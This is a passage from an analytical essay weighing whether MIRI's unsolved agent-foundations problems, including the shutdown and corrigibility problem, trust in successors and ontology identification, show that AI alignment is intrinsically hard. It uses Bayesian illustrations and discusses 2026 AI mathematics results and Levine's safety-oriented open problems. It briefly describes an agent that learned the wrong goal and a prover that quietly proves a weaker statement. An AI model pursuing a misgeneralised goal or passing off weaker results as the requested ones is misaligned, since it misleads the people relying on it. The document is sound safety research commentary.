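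Christiano gives reasons to doubt both halves of this argument. He says an AI does not have to end the danger by itself. It could reduce the risk by speeding up alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, or by taking opportunities that an unaligned AI would have used to grow. He also argues that alignment does not always require understanding how a mind works. Nobody understands human minds well, but Christiano thinks that if people had been bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, they would quite likely have both qualities across the present range of human behaviour. He expects such breeding to fail eventually, far beyond current human abilities. Kosoy is interested in AI that may reach that level, so the breeding analogy doesn't refute her. But it does suggest that, before AI reaches that level, developers could get useful work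 from systems they do not fully understand.

Even if Kosoy is right, her argument shows only that we need to understand agency, which may not require solving MIRI's problems as MIRI stated them. A better understanding might show that a problem never arises, as her framework does for the Löbian obstacle.

The reviewers in 2016 raised a similar doubt about self-trust. One thought that AI would reason mainly by rules of thumb, so a difficulty about formal proof would probably not matter in our world. Another expected no such difficulty for an AI that judged its own reliability by the kind of evidence people use to judge theirs. Soares agreed with much of this and noted that humans more or less manage to trust themselves. But he argued that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that cannot work, the approximation probably won't work either. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard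 it would be to align an AI smarter than humans without a principled understanding of its reasoning.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that people defend MIRI's research with four different arguments, which need different things to be true:

| Argument | What the research is supposed to provide | Is alignment hopeless without it? |
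|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some help with topics relevant to safety | No |
| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about agents, perhaps without an exact theory | Yes |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe AI | Yes |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do | Yes |

Building one safe AI is a much smaller task than predicting what every AI will do, just as an engineer can build a sound bridge without knowing when every existing bridge will fall. Rice and Manheim found critics who attributed the prediction argument to MIRI, but no one at MIRI who made it. If MIRI's research failed only to produce a theory of every possible AI, that would be weak evidence about whether anyone can build a safe one.

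Rice and Manheim also report the objections of Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy. He observed in 2017 that AIXI, which closely resembles the kind of theory MIRI wanted, did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. He also thought that such a theory might require too much computation to be practical. They add that MIRI's research is redundant if some combination of easier approaches is enough. They set out the case for the research as a logical formula, and one of its conditions is that safety work based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed.

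This condition is a problem for anyone who cites MIRI's failure as evidence that alignment is hard. They first have to show that the other approaches will fail too, and if they could show that, they would have little need for the evidence from MIRI.

The premise would be false if a bypass let developers build safe AI without ever solving any of MIRI's four problems. The bypass would have to keep an AI safe at the level of ability where mistakes become catastrophic, and keep working when people or AI systems build the next generation. It also could not contain the original problem in another form, as Soares suspected Drexler's plan to divide AI into narrow services did.

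Christiano points out that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, meaning that only one of them has to come true. Suppose there are three possible bypasses and each has a 20% chance of being sufficient. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

But they might share a weakness. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a sharp left turn that would defeat all three, and that each has a 40% chance of working otherwise. Each bypass still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to

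0.5 · (1 − 0.6³) ≈ 39%.

Having several approaches helps in both cases, though less when one event could ruin them all.

### How far should anyone's opinion move?

The remaining premise, that nobody else has solved the problems, is roughly true if a solution must meet all of MIRI's requirements. But later programmes have removed the Löbian obstacle and solved weakened or restricted versions of much of the rest. For each kind of result, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that alignment is intrinsically hard by the probability of that result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

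The following numbers are only for illustration. Suppose someone begins with even odds that alignment is intrinsically hard. They think a group like MIRI would fail with probability 0.98 if it is, and 0.70 if it is not. After learning that MIRI failed, their odds are

1 · 0.98/0.70 = 1.4,

which is a probability of 1.4/2.4, or about 58%. They then hear about a later success.

| Later news | Probability of the news if alignment is intrinsically hard, compared with if it is not | Resulting probability that it is intrinsically hard |
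|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58% |
| Someone solves the same problem | 1 to 5 | 22% |
| Someone solves a weakened problem | 0.8 to 0.9 | 55% |

Solving the weakened problem is little evidence about whether alignment is intrinsically hard, because people would probably solve it either way. So it matters a great deal whether a later result has changed the problem. Even the figure of 22% gives a success too much weight if it concerns only one of the four problems. For example, a utility function that met all of MIRI's conditions for shutdown would greatly change our view of corrigibility, but an AI might still misidentify diamond.

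The calculation depends most on the figure of 0.70, the chance that MIRI would have failed at a problem that is not intrinsically hard. Someone who agrees with Christiano might put it at 0.95, and MIRI's failure would then raise the probability that alignment is intrinsically hard only from 50% to 51%. If a large, well-staffed field had tried and failed, the figure might be 0.30, and the probability would rise to 77%.

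Repeated retreats to weaker problems are slight evidence that alignment is intrinsically hard. Suppose a group that sets out to solve the full problem ends up with only a weakened solution 60% of the time if alignment is intrinsically hard, and 50% of the time if it is not. One such retreat raises the probability that alignment is intrinsically hard from 58% to 63%, and four independent ones raise it to 74%. This does not contradict the table, which considers only whether a weakened problem has a solution, and not whether the people who solved it had set out to solve the full problem.

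The moves to easier problems are not independent, and some were not responses to failure. If quick results bring funding and career advancement, as Wentworth suspects, researchers will turn to easier questions however hard the original one is. Thornley dropped MIRI's condition about new agents when he defined his problem, rather than after trying and failing to meet it. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence that alignment is intrinsically hard than four separate failures would be.

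### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

AI systems have now shown that a long record of human failure can be a misleading sign of how hard a problem is. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers that its model had produced on open problems in most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 major problems and obtained results on 372, or roughly 9%. The model fully solved 63% of those and settled special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

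*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported in early December that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

Far more people had failed to solve some of these problems than ever worked at MIRI. If a whole field can fail to solve a problem for decades and someone can then solve it in an afternoon, a small institute's failure over about ten years is weak evidence that a problem is hard for anyone. This strengthens Christiano's objection, although he made it before any of these results existed.

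The same results also show that stating a problem exactly is not enough for the model to solve it, since it made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems it attempted. We would therefore learn little if it failed at an exact version of MIRI's shutdown problem, but a great deal if it succeeded, provided that version captured what MIRI wanted.

The main difference between alignment and the problems on OpenAI's list is that mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely enough to recognise a solution. MIRI did this for the Löbian obstacle and for parts of the shutdown problem, but not for ontology identification or value specification as a whole. If well-posed problems may now be solved quickly, much of the remaining difficulty in alignment lies in stating the problems precisely.

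It is less clear how much AI can help with that. In August 2026, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics "or posing interesting new conjectures". He also said it had failed at other major problems, apparently including some as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. A rival company's model solved that problem three months later, and Brown's remark about conjectures may become outdated just as quickly.

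Yudkowsky had argued, in an email that Soares published with his replies to the reviewers, that most of the benefit of MIRI's work came from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open. Armstrong's utility indifference, for example, "completely failed to work", but Yudkowsky still counted it as a large step forward. It gave people a proposal and let them say exactly what was wrong with it, when previously they had only joked that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch.

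Yudkowsky also expected the methods that eventually work in a real AI to have cores so simple that reviewers would think they could have invented them themselves. He took a complicated proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he is right, a problem may look hopeless until shortly before someone solves it, and MIRI's lack of a solution is weak evidence of how far away one is.

### Mathematics or science?

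The difficulty of posing these problems has led to a dispute about what kind of subject agent foundations is. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argued that it is not quite mathematics or science. Its researchers want to understand agents in the real world, but they work almost entirely by thinking and proving theorems. They also do not yet know which mathematical objects they should prove theorems about.

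Altair's earlier plan, *My research agenda in agent foundations*, shows how much of the work comes before any theorem. Many of its questions are about how to precisely define terms such as "agent" and "optimisation" (the process by which a system steers itself towards a small set of outcomes). Altair tests possible definitions on examples such as a ball rolling down a hill, a cap that keeps water in a bottle, biological evolution, and humans. No model could prove or disprove such a definition, because the question is whether it captures what people care about.

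Altair compares the subject with the theory of computation. Turing was trying to understand something real, and he seems not to have needed experiments. Once he had a good definition, others could answer important questions by reasoning alone. Altair sees no use for experiments at present, because today's AI models do not display the powerful agency the theory is about.

One reader objected that computation may be exceptional in having such a neat definition, since many other ideas that seem clear never get one. The reader added that humans and current AI models can be studied. Both act like agents in some ways but not in others, and it takes observation to find out which. A theory that explains nothing about either of them might explain nothing about the first dangerous AI. Someone else defended Altair with examples of concepts that came from pure thought, such as Einstein's account of simultaneity.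 The first reader replied that those theories lasted because scientists later tested and corrected them.

Altair is right that experiments cannot supply a missing definition, but the critic has the better argument about how to tell a good definition from one that is elegant but irrelevant. Who is right matters less for whether MIRI's failure shows that alignment is intrinsically hard. If Altair is right, the field lacks an idea and could find it as suddenly as Turing found his. If the critic is right, there may be no neat theory of agency for MIRI to find, but developers who rely on experiments could still succeed. The critic's view also allows a worse possibility, that agency is too untidy for any method to give reliable guarantees, but we cannot tell from MIRI's record whether that is so.

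Mathematicians who have looked at these questions report similar trouble. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 online discussion about what mathematicians should do now that AI can prove so much, one participant described many problems in agent foundations as "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable". The participant's example of an ill-defined problem was how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. No such situation exists, so people have to decide by philosophical argument what properties the reasoning should have. The intractable problems often concern arbitrary computer programs, which are difficult to prove anything about. The participant said that progress requires versions that are tractable and still relevant to AI, and a working mathematician agreed.

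Another participant, who had worked on alignment, doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts that matter, because so few people are willing to live with an unresolved question for years. They thought that even three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution. This estimate is more pessimistic than Christiano's, but it supports his point about MIRI, because if the task requires that much work, a small group would have failed whether or not it was intrinsically hard.

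### An invitation to mathematicians

Levine has made the most deliberate attempt so far to turn safety questions into problems that mathematicians can start on at once. His invitation of September 2026 asks them to choose theorems partly by how much they would help humanity to steer its own technology. He wants AI to be legible, meaning that researchers can understand how it represents concepts, steerable, meaning that simple interventions change its behaviour predictably, and cooperative with people and other AI systems. He chose these dry terms because he thinks it possible to define and measure them. Each section is addressed to a different field and ends with at least one open problem:

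| Field | Open problem, in outline |
|---|---|
| Logic | How long can the proofs promised by Löb's theorem be? |
| Probability | How many experiments does it take to work out an agent's model of the world from its choices? |
| Algebra | When does a common method for finding concepts inside a neural network find the real ones? |
| Algebra | How much performance must a network give up to keep its concepts easy to separate? |
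| Algebra | Which of several possible methods will a network learn for a simple algebraic operation? |
| Analysis and geometry | Do the simplest solutions to a small arithmetic task always work in a way that people can read? |
| Analysis and geometry | How does a measure of a network's complexity change as it learns in stages? |
| Analysis and geometry | Does a network trained to reach a coin learn to reach the coin, or only to move right? |

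The problem from logic is directly relevant to trust in successors, and the problems about concepts are close to ontology identification. None of the eight problems requires designing an agent that accepts correction.

The problem from probability shows what can be lost by making a question exact. It builds on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's theorem that an agent performing well under many changes to its environment reveals its model of that environment through its choices. Suppose an AI chooses between two drugs. Drug A can cure only patients with a certain gene, and drug B only patients without it. An experimenter varies the share of patients who have the gene and tells the AI that share. If the AI aims only to cure as many patients as possible and switches from B to A when the share reaches 25%, it must estimate that A is three times as effective for patients with the gene as B is for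 patients without it, because 0.25 · 3 = 0.75 · 1.

This works because we know what the AI wants. An AI that thought the drugs equally effective but valued a cure by drug A three times as highly would switch at the same point. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its beliefs from behaviour alone. Kosoy's preference for goals that are simple to describe would be one such assumption. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent's goal is known, but anyone trying to learn human values has to find that out. In the terms used here, the exact problem is a restricted one.

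The coin problem keeps more of the original difficulty. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained an agent in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still went right. Levine reduces the game to one dimension, lets the coin move in a chosen fraction of the training runs, and asks how likely a small network is to learn the wrong goal. The answer is known for linear agents, the simplest kind, but not for a network two units wide, even when the coin never moves in training. This is a precise case of the question of whether a superintelligent AI trained on diamonds would want diamonds. Solving it would not settle that question, but the method might extend to larger networks.

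One of the other problems includes finding the right definition. An existing measure of complexity makes sense only where a network has finished learning, and the task is to find what should replace it at the plateaus along the way. Levine suggests a candidate, but a mathematician has to decide whether it is the right one before proving anything.

AI wrote much of the material behind the invitation. One night in July 2026, Anthropic's Fable produced about 200 pages of open problems while Levine slept. He then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. During these checks, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof of the bounded Löb theorem, and Critch then corrected the proof. AI can already produce exact problems in large numbers and find mistakes that experts have missed.

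A theorem's relevance is much harder to check than its proof. Levine gives the example of an AI tool that proves inequalities. It may return a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the one the mathematician using it had in mind, and a proof checker will accept it. The same could happen with a theorem about corrigibility. To notice, someone would have to compare the theorem's statement with what MIRI wanted a corrigible agent to do and why.
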